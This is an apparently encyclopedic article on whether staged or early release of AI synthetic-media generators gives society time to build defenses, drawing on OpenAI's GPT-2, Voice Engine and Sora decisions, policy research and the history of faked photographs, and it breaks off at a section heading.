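# Does Gradual Deployment Give Societies Time to Build Defenses Against Synthetic Media?

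## The claim that gradual release gives society time to prepare

Synthetic media are texts, images, sound recordings and videos that software has generated or altered. Today the software is usually a generative AI model, a program that has learned patterns from a huge number of examples and generates new material on request. The kind of synthetic media that causes the most worry is the deepfake, an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The tools are now consumer products. Sharma (2026), in *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*, described making a digital double in Google's Gemini app. The subscriber turns their head in front of the phone's camera and reads out some numbers, and seconds later the app can produce videos in which a copy of them speaks. By November 2026 Google had a video model that made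 15-second clips, and according to Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, people could try some of its features for free.

Companies that build synthetic media generators have sometimes released them in stages, sometimes demonstrated them without releasing them, and sometimes released them while they still worked badly. One defense of all three approaches is that people and institutions need time to get used to a new capability, and gradual release lets them adjust before it is powerful and widespread. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made versions of this argument, the acclimatization rationale, since 2019.

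On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, though it often took a few tries. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, and argued only that fewer organizations would do so at first and that the AI community would gain time to discuss the implications. It also said that readers should grow more skeptical of text online, researchers should look for countermeasures, governments should consider tracking the spread of the technology, and politicians might consider penalties for misuse.

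By 2023 OpenAI was applying the argument to everything it made. In February of that year, it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans, gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place. In April, it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that "society must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". It added that firsthand use had helped people join the debate more effectively than they otherwise would have.

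The blogger Scott Alexander, in his reply to OpenAI's February post, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, objected that the argument as written does not support developing AI at full speed. A release policy determines when people get access to a capability that already exists. If capabilities are developed faster, society has less time to adjust to each one, however carefully a company releases it. OpenAI had partly conceded this in its post, writing that slowing down might be important to give society enough time to adapt.

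### Three policies with one justification

Staged release means putting out weaker versions of a model first, or giving the same version to a few users first, and then widening access in steps. OpenAI adopted the term for GPT-2 in May 2019, when it published a second, somewhat larger version and shared the two largest with partners who were working on society's preparedness for such models. OpenAI wrote that the purpose was "to give people time to assess the properties of these models", to discuss what they meant for society, and to evaluate the effects after each stage. On this account, the weaker version serves as a trial that lets the company and everyone else learn whether people misuse it before the stronger one becomes public.

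Preview without release means showing the public what a system can do while keeping it from general use. The clearest case is Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI first developed it in late 2022, began testing it privately with a small group of partners about a year later, and described it to the public on March 29, 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The company wrote that it had chosen to "preview but not widely release" the technology, and it hoped the preview would show the need for stronger defenses as well as the model's uses. That June, in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it repeated that people around the world should understand where the technology was heading whether or not OpenAI ever deployed it widely. This approach relies entirely on the demonstration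 to show people what is possible, so that they can prepare before anyone can use that system on them.

Early exposure means releasing a system widely while it is still limited, so that people learn from using it and from seeing what others make with it. On December 9, 2024, OpenAI gave this reason for releasing Sora, its video generator. *Sora is here* (2024) acknowledged that the model often got physics wrong and struggled with complicated action over longer clips. It said OpenAI was releasing the technology now "to give society time to explore its possibilities and co-develop norms and ...". On this view, the flaws are useful because people who see generated video while the flaws are still visible will have had some practice by the time the flaws are gone.

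Actual launches mix the policies. OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, ten months before it sold access to subscribers. At the subscriber launch, it let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people. The company has withdrawn the product as of April 2026. Google also released its tool for making digital doubles in steps. Sharma reported that the tool's videos carry an invisible watermark, which lets software identify them later, and that users must be at least 18. This staged release does not show that Google meant to give society time to adjust, since companies also widen access gradually to save computing power or to find faults.

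### Where the policies conflict

Staged release and previews limit access to a capability so that society has time to prepare, while early exposure gives people access so that they can adjust to it. A company has to favor one approach for any one capability at a given time, and the choice depends on the factual question of what makes people prepare.

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, it assumed that a warning could be enough. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, took nearly the opposite view when he spoke to journalists on October 6, 2025, a week after OpenAI launched a video app built on a new model, Sora 2. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports him saying that people do not pay attention when OpenAI talks about its technology, only when it releases something. He expected other companies to offer good video models before long, with none of OpenAI's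 safeguards, and wanted to use the interval to make society understand that software could now produce video almost indistinguishable from real footage. He said technology and society had to evolve together, adding, "I believe that works, and I actually don't know anything else that works."

He made the same case that month on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*). He said the world would soon have to contend with models that could deepfake anyone, and that Sora was an early example. He added, "You can't just drop the thing at the end." Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, made much the same argument on a podcast from another investor (Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*). He spoke of not "dropping bombshells on the world" after a research breakthrough and said, "We want to co-evolve society with the technology."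 Peebles looked further ahead than Altman and wanted people to start working out rules for a future in which digital copies of themselves carry out tasks on their own.

If Altman is right that hardly anyone acts on a demonstration, the Voice Engine preview could never have achieved much. If demonstrations do move people to act, OpenAI could have prepared people with less harm by demonstrating Sora instead of releasing it for general use. Altman's remark that he knew of nothing else that works is a statement of belief, and OpenAI had tried another approach, the Voice Engine preview, eighteen months earlier.

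OpenAI has also changed its account of its own history. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, it attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. It said it now believed in continuous progress and in iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed this. As Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he answered that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution had depended on expecting a jump. The record from 2019 mostly supports him, although in February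 of that year OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months, not to release the model in further stages.

Outside critics doubted the newer policy. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little from one another, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things*, an Axios article on the launch of the Sora app, described it as another step in society's grudging adjustment to AI, but also as a return to the old habit of asking forgiveness instead of permission. Altman himself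 told a16z that OpenAI also had other reasons for releasing Sora, including that people loved it, it would help research, and it was fun. These motives do not settle whether the release helps people adjust, because a company can have its own reasons for releasing a product and still be right that the release helps.

In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the old worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but had helped lead OpenAI to iterative deployment. "Society and technology co-evolve," he wrote, "and that requires time." He could also imagine periods when the company would give users less power in exchange for more resilience. Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Built for broad benefit* an international organization that could make it possible to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, so that society's resilience could keep pace. Both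 documents concern AI in general rather than voices or videos, but they allow for restraint as a way to give society time, which the remarks of October 2025 had left little room for.

### What counts as a defense

A company can learn a lot from a release without protecting anyone from its competitors' products. Within days of launching the Sora app, OpenAI dropped a policy that let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners objected. In *Sora update #1*, Altman explained that with a product out, the company could "do more than just theorize". The change affected what one app would produce, but it has no effect on videos made with other software, and Altman was predicting a great many of those. The defenses that matter for the acclimatization rationale are the ones that still work when a fake comes from somewhere else, and they fall into three kinds.

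Norms are shared expectations about acceptable behavior that colleagues, employers or audiences enforce. A newsroom's ban on altered photographs, for example, can apply to everyone who works there but not to a stranger with an anonymous account.

Verification practices are ways of checking where an item came from and whether anyone has changed it. An editor can call the supposed source of a recording. Software can read provenance data, which is attached to a file and records its origin and later changes. OpenAI put this data in every Sora video, added a visible watermark by default, and called its safeguards imperfect. Provenance data and watermarks protect people only if enough generators add them, they survive copying, and someone checks for them.

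Institutional defenses are laws, duties placed on online platforms, and procedures inside organizations. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, its first recommendation was that banks phase out voice as proof of a customer's identity. It also asked for policies to protect people's voices, public education, and faster adoption of techniques for tracing recordings. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI drew a broader comparison to the field of cybersecurity that grew up around the internet, and Altman and Pachocki drew one to the seatbelts, traffic laws, licenses and crash tests that made cars fit for general use. In neither case was protection ready before the danger appeared, and OpenAI did not claim it was.

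Public skepticism, which OpenAI asked for in 2019, is harder to count as a defense. The useful skill is discernment, the ability to tell genuine items from fake ones. Someone who doubts everything will reject more fakes but also more genuine recordings. General doubt also increases the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

Most of the work of preparing falls to people outside the AI companies, such as legislators, bank managers, editors and social network operators. A release policy can give them time, but it cannot make them use it. To check whether they do, one can record when each capability was first demonstrated in public, when wide access began, and when a working defense existed. Wide access begins when an ordinary person can use the capability from at least one supplier, including through an open-weight model, whose trained parameters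 anyone can download, run and modify. The lead time is the time between the first public demonstration and wide access. The unprotected period runs from wide access until a working defense exists.

The evidence then has to show how long defenses took, counted both from the demonstration and from wide access, and whether a slower rollout made them arrive sooner relative to the threat. The second is harder to show, because a law that passes two years after a staged release might have passed on the same day without the staging. A delay shortens the unprotected period only if people work on the defense in the meantime. What made them start serious work, whether a demonstration, a scandal or harm, therefore matters as much as the dates. A bank uses the lead time if it abandons voice login after hearing a convincing demonstration, but not if it waits until customers have lost money, even if the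 warning came years before.

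## When a delay shortens the period without defenses

Preparing for synthetic media often means changing how people and institutions behave rather than changing the generator. A bank might drop voice login, for example. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from an existing AI capability, taking its spread as given. They compare it to preparing for a warmer climate, as distinct from cutting emissions.

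### Where a delay acts

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps. Someone creates a capability (development), it becomes available to users (diffusion), somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm (use), the use does immediate damage (initial harm), and wider consequences follow (impact). In one of their examples, software that makes convincing fake video exists and has spread, and someone uses it to impersonate an election candidate. Voters then believe something false, and the result no longer reflects what they wanted, or people stop trusting elections.

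Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through criminal penalties for election interference or a requirement that people prove they are human before opening a social media account. Defense, in Bernardi and colleagues' narrow sense, reduces the chance that a fake, once made, deceives anyone, for example through provenance data, detection software or public awareness campaigns. Remedy limits the damage once voters have been deceived, through a public investigation or, in an extreme case, a new election. All three are defenses in the ordinary sense of the word. Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations and make no claim about their merits, so the framework helps people look for defenses but is not evidence that any of them work.

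Staged release acts earlier, at the diffusion step, and does not by itself produce any adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues still advise AI companies to stage their releases because this gives society more time to adapt. They add that a limited release is a chance to see how people use a system before access widens.

They also explain why people might waste that time. Even when some groups understand a risk and know what to do about it, others may not, institutions may lack the money or skill to act, and countries may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. If defenses against synthetic media took that long, a delay of a few months would make little difference. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measurable indicators of how well a society can cope with shocks from advanced AI. Comparing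 these indicators before and after a delay could show whether anyone had used the time.

### Why access rarely narrows again

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes how a capability gets from the laboratory to regular misuse. Attackers have to notice it, believe it will help them, and turn it into something they can operate, and they will keep using it only if it benefits them. A ready-made product removes most of the difficulty of making the capability usable. Researchers had been able to generate fairly good images of nonexistent people for well over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. People who ran fake accounts could then use the generated faces without changing their routine, and a reverse image search would no longer expose them. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, whose developers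 had not shared their code, had by then existed for three years without becoming an easy product.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call this movement the access ratchet, because people can rarely undo an increase in access. Misuse is much harder to deal with once it is easy and has proved profitable. In a footnote, they suggest that slowing the ratchet might provide enough time to strengthen a "sociotechnical immune system", by which they seem to mean the combined defenses of platforms, institutions and the public. They hope this system could stop what they call a disinformation ratchet, in which people win power through disinformation, then use that power to spread more of it and weaken countermeasures. If they are right about this, damage done before defenses are ready can also delay those defenses.

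They do not recommend delay in every case, and they list problems with limiting access to research. One is the defector problem, in which some researchers or companies may ignore an agreement to hold back and gain a competitive edge. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, found something similar already happening. Large laboratories withheld the full versions of risky models while free websites and programs offered simplified forms of the same services, including a program that let anyone make deepfakes.

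The slow drip problem is that research often advances in steps so small that nobody can say which one is dangerous. This makes it harder to apply Robert Trager's advice that releases should be frequent and differ little from one another. Small steps are easier to absorb, but they may never give a bank or a legislature an obvious moment to act.

Open-weight models make both problems worse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint paper from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Users can run the model without the software that would label its output, and can remove labeling built into the model. Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing each new model with what people can already get, so that a model that only matches existing tools counts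 as adding little risk. On that test alone, a long series of small steps could each pass while the total danger grew. They recognize this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

Developers can still stage an open release until they publish the weights. Z.AI gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But one company cannot hold back the others. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that in cybersecurity, progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, irrelevant.

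### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that access to dangerous AI will spread and asks what people can do beforehand. Toner is responding to a 2025 proposal to keep such AI away from malicious actors indefinitely. She thinks this would fail and require intrusive surveillance, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. The best model may cost more every year, but a task that needs a world-class computing cluster now will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years.

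Toner's examples are hacking and biological weapons, but the distinction also applies well to synthetic media. A cloned voice only has to be good enough to fool a relative on the telephone. An older voice model remains just as convincing after a laboratory builds a better one.

Toner calls the interval before a capability spreads an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A podcast summary, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, counts the buffer from the first demonstration of a capability, which makes it the same as the lead time. In Toner's essay it can begin earlier, as soon as someone can clearly forecast the capability. There are therefore two ways to lengthen it. Companies can hold back wide access for a limited time, and Toner approves of the present lag of months or years between the leading closed models and their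 open equivalents. Researchers can also improve their forecasts so that work on defenses starts sooner, which has the advantage of not requiring users to wait for a product or competitors to cooperate.

Toner admits that the buffers may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. A new technique might suddenly make models that everyone already has much more capable, leaving companies no release to delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns decision-makers against assuming that past gaps between a capability's first appearance and its wide use will hold for AI. Sufficiently capable systems might shorten the gap by helping with their own deployment.

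### Who makes better use of the warning

Both attackers and defenders learn from a public demonstration. Ovadya and Whittlestone apply the term "attention hazard" to research that draws attention to a harmful use, and they see no easy way around the problem. Telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until there is some public concern about cloned voices, but scammers who see the same publicity learn that cloned voices might be worth trying.

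*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain more if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to apply it, so those who gain most are skilled enough to use a published method but not to invent it. Defenders gain more if they did not already know of the problem, if many more people start working on it, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread to everyone who needs it.

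Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software often favors defenders, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming the same about their own work, because misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, which a software update can't change. In one case they cited, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained. Even a good detector might be impractical, since it could mean monitoring calls, paying for a lot of computing and raising false alarms about ordinary conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

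They also answered the argument that someone else will soon publish anyway, writing that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable rule for a profession, but it does not help a company predict what its rivals will do.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) modeled a contest over software flaws in which an AI laboratory decides when the attacker and the defender each receive its new model. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write a program that exploits it. When both sides moved together from an older AI model to a much better one, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender ended up hardly better off. Withholding the new model from both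 sides left neither with an advantage. Giving it to the defender first helped. In the case the paper examines most closely, the laboratory's best choice was a head start of about 168 days, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release.

The exact number of days deserves little weight. The success rates came from a language model simulating a panel of five experts, and the contest leaves out competition between laboratories, which is the defector problem. The result also depends on defenders needing the new model. Someone building a detector for a particular voice generator needs samples from it, so researchers are at a disadvantage if the company has refused them access. But a legislator drafting a law against impersonation needs no access, so a preview could be enough for that kind of defense. Defenders can also fail to use early access. *Asymmetry by Design*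 (2025), which argues for giving AI to cyber defenders first, notes that they often adopt new tools more slowly than attackers do.

### The arithmetic of a delay

A small formula brings these arguments together. It is this reference's own simplification and does not come from any of the works above. Count time in months from the first public demonstration of a capability, which happens at month 0. Wide access begins at month A, so A is also the lead time. Serious work on a defense starts at month S and takes d months. The unprotected period, U, is then

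U = max(0, S + d − A)

The defense is ready at month S + d, and the subtraction gives how many months late it is. If it is ready before wide access begins, the unprotected period is zero. The table shows some cases, mostly for a defense that takes two years.

| Case | A | S | d | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts at the demonstration | 9 | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Work starts at the demonstration, and wide access comes nine months later | 18 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
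| Work starts only at wide access | any | same as A | 24 | 24 |
| A rival releases the capability at month 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 20 |
| Wide access comes at month 18, but limited access slows the defenders | 18 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| A small early release causes a warning incident at month 3 | 18 | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| The early release causes the incident and also spurs rivals | 10 | 3 | 24 | 17 |

If people start building defenses at the demonstration, each month that the company delays wide access shortens the unprotected period by a month. Moving wide access from month 9 to month 18 cuts it from 15 months to 6. If they start only at wide access, S equals A, and the unprotected period is 24 months however long the company delays. Altman's remark that people pay attention only to releases implies this second case.

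Some reporting rules encourage a late start on defenses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, mostly require companies to report an incident only once it has caused harm. These rules cover serious AI incidents in general, and people can start work on a defense without a report. But reports made only after harm will seldom prompt this work during the lead time.

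Many delays fall between these two cases. As long as U stays above zero, a change of policy alters it by the change in S, plus the change in d, minus the change in A. A nine-month delay therefore helps only if it delays completion of the defensive work by less than nine months. If limited access makes the work take 30 months instead of 24, the delay shortens the unprotected period by only three months, from 15 to 12, instead of nine. Giving defenders early access, as Landolt and colleagues propose, is a way to recover the lost time.

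The company that stages a release also does not choose A. It may plan for month 18, but a rival may end the lead time at month 4. The unprotected period is then 20 months, even if defenders started at once. The benefit of better forecasts depends less on what rivals do. If people began work six months before the demonstration, S would be −6, and with wide access at month 9 the unprotected period would be 9 months instead of 15. To get the same improvement through delay, every supplier would have to wait another six months.

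The last two cases in the table represent early exposure. Suppose someone misuses an early version, weaker than the full capability, at month 3, and the scandal prompts people to start work on defenses. If wide access to the full capability comes at month 18, the unprotected period is 9 months. That is much shorter than the 24 months that would result if nobody acted until wide access, but longer than the 6 months that would have followed a prompt response to the demonstration.

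A successful early product can also show competitors that there is a market. If they bring wide access forward to month 10, the unprotected period rises to 17 months, which erases more than half of the early release's advantage over a late start. The scandal may not discourage them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build AGI, predicts that a limited disaster will do little to slow the race and can speed it up when developers hold certain beliefs about their rivals. In the model, only a disaster bad enough to bring new liability rules or similar measures would change developers' incentives. The model assumes the winner takes nearly everything, which is less plausible for a video app, so it supports the concern about rivals only loosely.

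### Limits of the formula

The formula treats a defense as finished once it works, but many defenses decay as generators improve. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an early example from the developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. When the developers filtered out the articles a detector could recognize, the rest were harder to detect unless they also trained the detector on many of them. Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei (2025), in *Synthetic Counteradaptation*, imagine watermarks decaying in a similar way. Governments require a watermark on all published AI content, and attackers learn to erase it from fakes and forge it on genuine recordings, which discredits real evidence. The scenario is speculative, but if something like it happened, the unprotected period would begin again with no new release to delay. A rule that employees must call back before sending money should last longer,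 because it does not depend on how convincing the voice is.

Some harms have no complete defense. A fake sexual image can humiliate the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake, so labels and detectors don't prevent the injury. In such a case, d has no end. Delaying the capability still protects people while the delay lasts, but this benefit comes from restricting access and would be the same if nobody used the time to prepare.

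The formula also counts months but doesn't measure the damage done in each. Six months without protection from a cheap and convincing generator could be worse than fifteen with a crude one, and skilled attackers may do harm before ordinary people have access. Defenses also arrive at different times in different places. One bank may drop voice login years before another does. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that whether an open-weight model is safe enough to release in a given country depends on how resilient that society is at the time. The length of the unprotected period after a single release date can therefore vary widely from place to place.

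## Photographs altered by hand, 1860s to 1930s

People began altering photographs almost as soon as photography was invented. The chemicals of the 1840s could rarely record both a landscape and the sky above it, so photographers joined two negatives, and many reused the same sky in many pictures. Portrait studios hired artists to retouch portraits to flatter customers. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, describes how photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep retouched pictures out of their exhibitions. Until digital editing began to spread in the 1980s, convincing alterations took a darkroom, training and patience. No AI company has proposed releasing a generator over nearly so long a period. If slow spread is enough to let people prepare, we should see evidence of that in the history of photography.

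### Ghosts, atrocities and fairies

In the early 1860s the Boston photographer William Mumler began selling portraits in which a pale second figure appeared behind the sitter. Mumler said the figures were spirits of the dead, but he made them with multiple exposures and, according to Stony Brook University's *What Spirit Photography can tell us about the Science behind Spiritualism*, reused old negatives so that living people appeared as ghosts. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* reports that the first of these figures was probably Hannah Frances Green, a photographer and medium who worked nearby.

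Many of Mumler's customers were grieving and wanted to believe him. He photographed Abraham Lincoln's widow with what looked like her husband's ghost resting his hands on her shoulders. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017) gives the example of John J. Glover of Quincy, Massachusetts, who insisted that the blurred old woman behind him in his photograph was his mother.

In 1869 Mumler faced a hearing in New York on charges of larceny and fraud. Expert witnesses testified that he had produced the ghosts by mechanical tricks. The showman P. T. Barnum testified that he had bought some of the pictures to exhibit as examples of humbug. According to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*, the prosecution showed that the same ghost appeared in photographs from Boston and New York, and that the person pictured as the ghost was still alive. The judge dropped the charges, saying that whatever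 he might believe about trickery, the prosecution had not proved its case. Writers often call this dismissal an acquittal. Mumler went back to spirit photography and, according to the museum, gloated a little in an 1875 pamphlet.

The hearing, which filled the cover of *Harper's Weekly*, warned the public widely about faked photographs. The *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on, and feared for private reputations and future historians, much as commentators on deepfakes did in 2018. Yet around 1920, fifty years after the method became public knowledge, William Hope was still using double and triple exposures to make spirit photographs, which were popular with families bereaved by the First World War. In Tucher's account, many of Mumler's sitters had chosen to trust their emotions over the experts, so a better explanation of the trick would probably not have changed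 their minds.

Eugène Appert, a Paris portrait photographer, altered photographs for a political purpose. In 1871, after the French army crushed the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had held the city that spring, he produced a series called *Les Crimes de la Commune*. He photographed the streets where killings had taken place, posed actors separately, and replaced their heads in the pictures with those of real Communards. Some faces came from his studio's stock and others from portraits he had taken of prisoners. He pasted the figures into the scenes and painted in smoke, blood and shadows. Captions made the scenes seem more authentic. One, on a picture of the killing of Dominican friars, gave the street, date and time of day.

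The prints and postcards sold widely, but it is uncertain how many buyers took them for real photographs. Habgood-Coote wrote in a Cardiff University blog post, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), that the pictures seemed to have convinced a large part of the French public. In a journal article two months later, he called the matter unclear and said only that people who knew nothing of photographic tricks would probably have taken the pictures seriously. He describes no scandal or reform that followed. In the 1930s, one historian noticed the acting but not the pasted heads, and still believed the pictures were real photographs of staged events.

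Starting in 1917, two young cousins in the English village of Cottingley photographed each other beside paper fairies they had cut out and pinned up, which took no darkroom skill. Warburton recalls in *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words* that Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, believed in these pictures as well as in spirit photographs. Experts checked the pictures but failed to expose the trick. A search for double exposures could not reveal it, because the paper fairies really had been in front of the camera. The cousins confessed only in 1983.

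### How faking became an offense in newspapers

Newspapers did develop a defense, which Tucher has traced through trade journals, handbooks and memoirs. For most of the nineteenth century, presses could not print photographs, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. After 1880, half-tone printing, which reproduces a photograph as a pattern of fine dots, let the mass press print them, but the habit of improving pictures continued. In 1884 the engraver Stephen Horgan wrote that "all photographs are altered to a greater or lesser degree" before they appeared in a newspaper.

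Photographs remained rare in daily papers throughout the 1880s and 1890s because many readers and editors preferred drawings. An artist could draw a galloping horse's legs clearly, or give a murder scene the right amount of horror. At the *New York Herald*, staff artists no longer had to visit the scene of a story before illustrating it.

People did not expect a picture of a current event to be more factual than any other picture. At Gettysburg in 1863, Alexander Gardner and Timothy O'Sullivan moved corpses and weapons to improve their compositions. They labeled the same bodies as Union soldiers in one image and as Confederates in another, taken from a different angle. Tucher argues that viewers had little reason to hold such photographs to the standard of a newspaper report, since they saw them in galleries, lectures and parlor albums.

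The argument about faking began with writing. From the mid-1880s, reporters cheerfully used "fake" for details they had invented to liven up a story. An 1894 handbook advised sticking to the truth in the essentials and using imagination for the rest. By the late 1890s, journalists on papers that promoted themselves as sources of verified facts considered such invention unprofessional, and "fake" had become an insult. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational *New York World* demanded accuracy on signs in its newsrooms.

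Photographers took up the word "fake" just as reporters were dropping it. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". Habgood-Coote quotes this in a passage on illustrated newspapers, but according to Tucher, the editor was describing photographers in general, and faking mostly meant retouching and similar improvements. In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he believed in faking, and the audience reportedly loved it. The following year, Edward Steichen argued that every photograph was a fake, because the photographer's choices always affected the print.

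Newspaper photographers, by contrast, publicly rejected faking. A 1900 article in the *American Annual of Photography* described news photography as a new occupation that did not need faking and put subject matter ahead of art. Trade journals began to expose offenders, including one newspaper that had printed a picture of the wrong city on fire and another that had erased a crowd of onlookers from a photograph of the king of England inspecting a machine gun. In 1905 a newspaper photographer wrote that the better papers never used fakes. By 1911 *Munsey's Magazine* was calling news photographers "the real reporters of the world's realism".

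Historians can therefore date the change in news photographers' public statements to between about 1900 and 1911. Tucher dates the wider debate, which also covered written stories, to between about 1885 and 1910. The norm took 20 to 30 years to form, counting from the arrival of half-tone printing. Whether photographers' behavior changed as quickly is harder to establish, because most of this evidence comes from trade journals in which they praised their own profession. Tucher notes that they attacked the most outrageous fakes but largely ignored small improvements to snow or sky. According to Habgood-Coote, manipulation became less common only after the 1930s, and newsrooms had to work out new rules when digital editing arrived after 1982.

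News photographers came to reject fakes in large part because they competed with artists. A photographer could not match an artist's imagination but could claim to have been at the scene, which an artist might not have been. Rejecting fakes also separated the new profession from art photographers and from disreputable newspapers. Smaller cameras and faster shutters helped too by capturing more lifelike scenes, as did the growing number of amateur photographers, who changed what the public expected of a photograph.

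A newspaper indifferent to respectability could ignore the norm. In the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated scandals with what it called composographs. Its staff photographed actors against staged backgrounds and combined these pictures with stock photographs of the people in the news. The Cardiff University post says the newspaper presented the composographs as genuine, though it was not a reliable source of news, and that its sexualized pictures of women earned it the nickname "the Pornographic". It is unclear how many readers believed the composographs, and the histories do not identify an exposure that ended the practice.

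### The 1912 bill against fraudulent photographs

The United States came close to trying a legal defense while the newspaper norm was still new. In 1911, shops in Washington sold tourists fake photographs of themselves with President William Howard Taft. According to *Faked Photographs*, a February 1912 newspaper report (Papers Past), visitors usually went home with a picture of themselves shaking the president's hand, and bridal couples were especially keen. The practice broke no law, but a federal attorney ordered it to stop, and the White House refused one shop's request to continue.

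Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* describes how fake photographs led to a bill in the US Senate. In 1912 the authorities found that a fugitive wanted for human trafficking was carrying a fake portrait of himself with President Taft, which he had reportedly used to gain his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a law, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had reportedly come across a photograph of himself with someone he had never met, introduced it on July 29. The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of anyone who had not given permission, punishable by up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000.

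Some newspapers welcomed Lodge's bill, but the magazine *American Photography* called it indefensible and warned that it would expose photographers and publishers to endless blackmail suits. The Senate apparently never voted on it. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* recounts that six weeks after Lodge introduced the bill, the *New-York Tribune* printed joke photographs of the three presidential candidates riding an elephant, a donkey and a moose, all faked by a commercial photography firm. The *Tribune* had told its readers in 1897 that the saying "photographs do not lie" was out of date. Soon after Woodrow Wilson became president, reports appeared of a new trade in fake photographs with him.

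Pessimists Archive blames the bill's failure on its breadth and its concern with speculative harms. The breadth may well have hurt it, since photographers objected to the bill on those grounds. The second criticism is less convincing, because a trafficker had already used one of these pictures, and without a vote there is little evidence of what senators thought. It is more revealing that the government acted after fakes had used the images of a president and a senator. Chicago police had arrested a gang in 1891 for selling fake nude pictures of society women, and in 1905 another gang was using indecent trick photographs for blackmail, but Pessimists Archive found no mention of these cases in the arguments for the bill.

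### Why a photograph needs a witness in court

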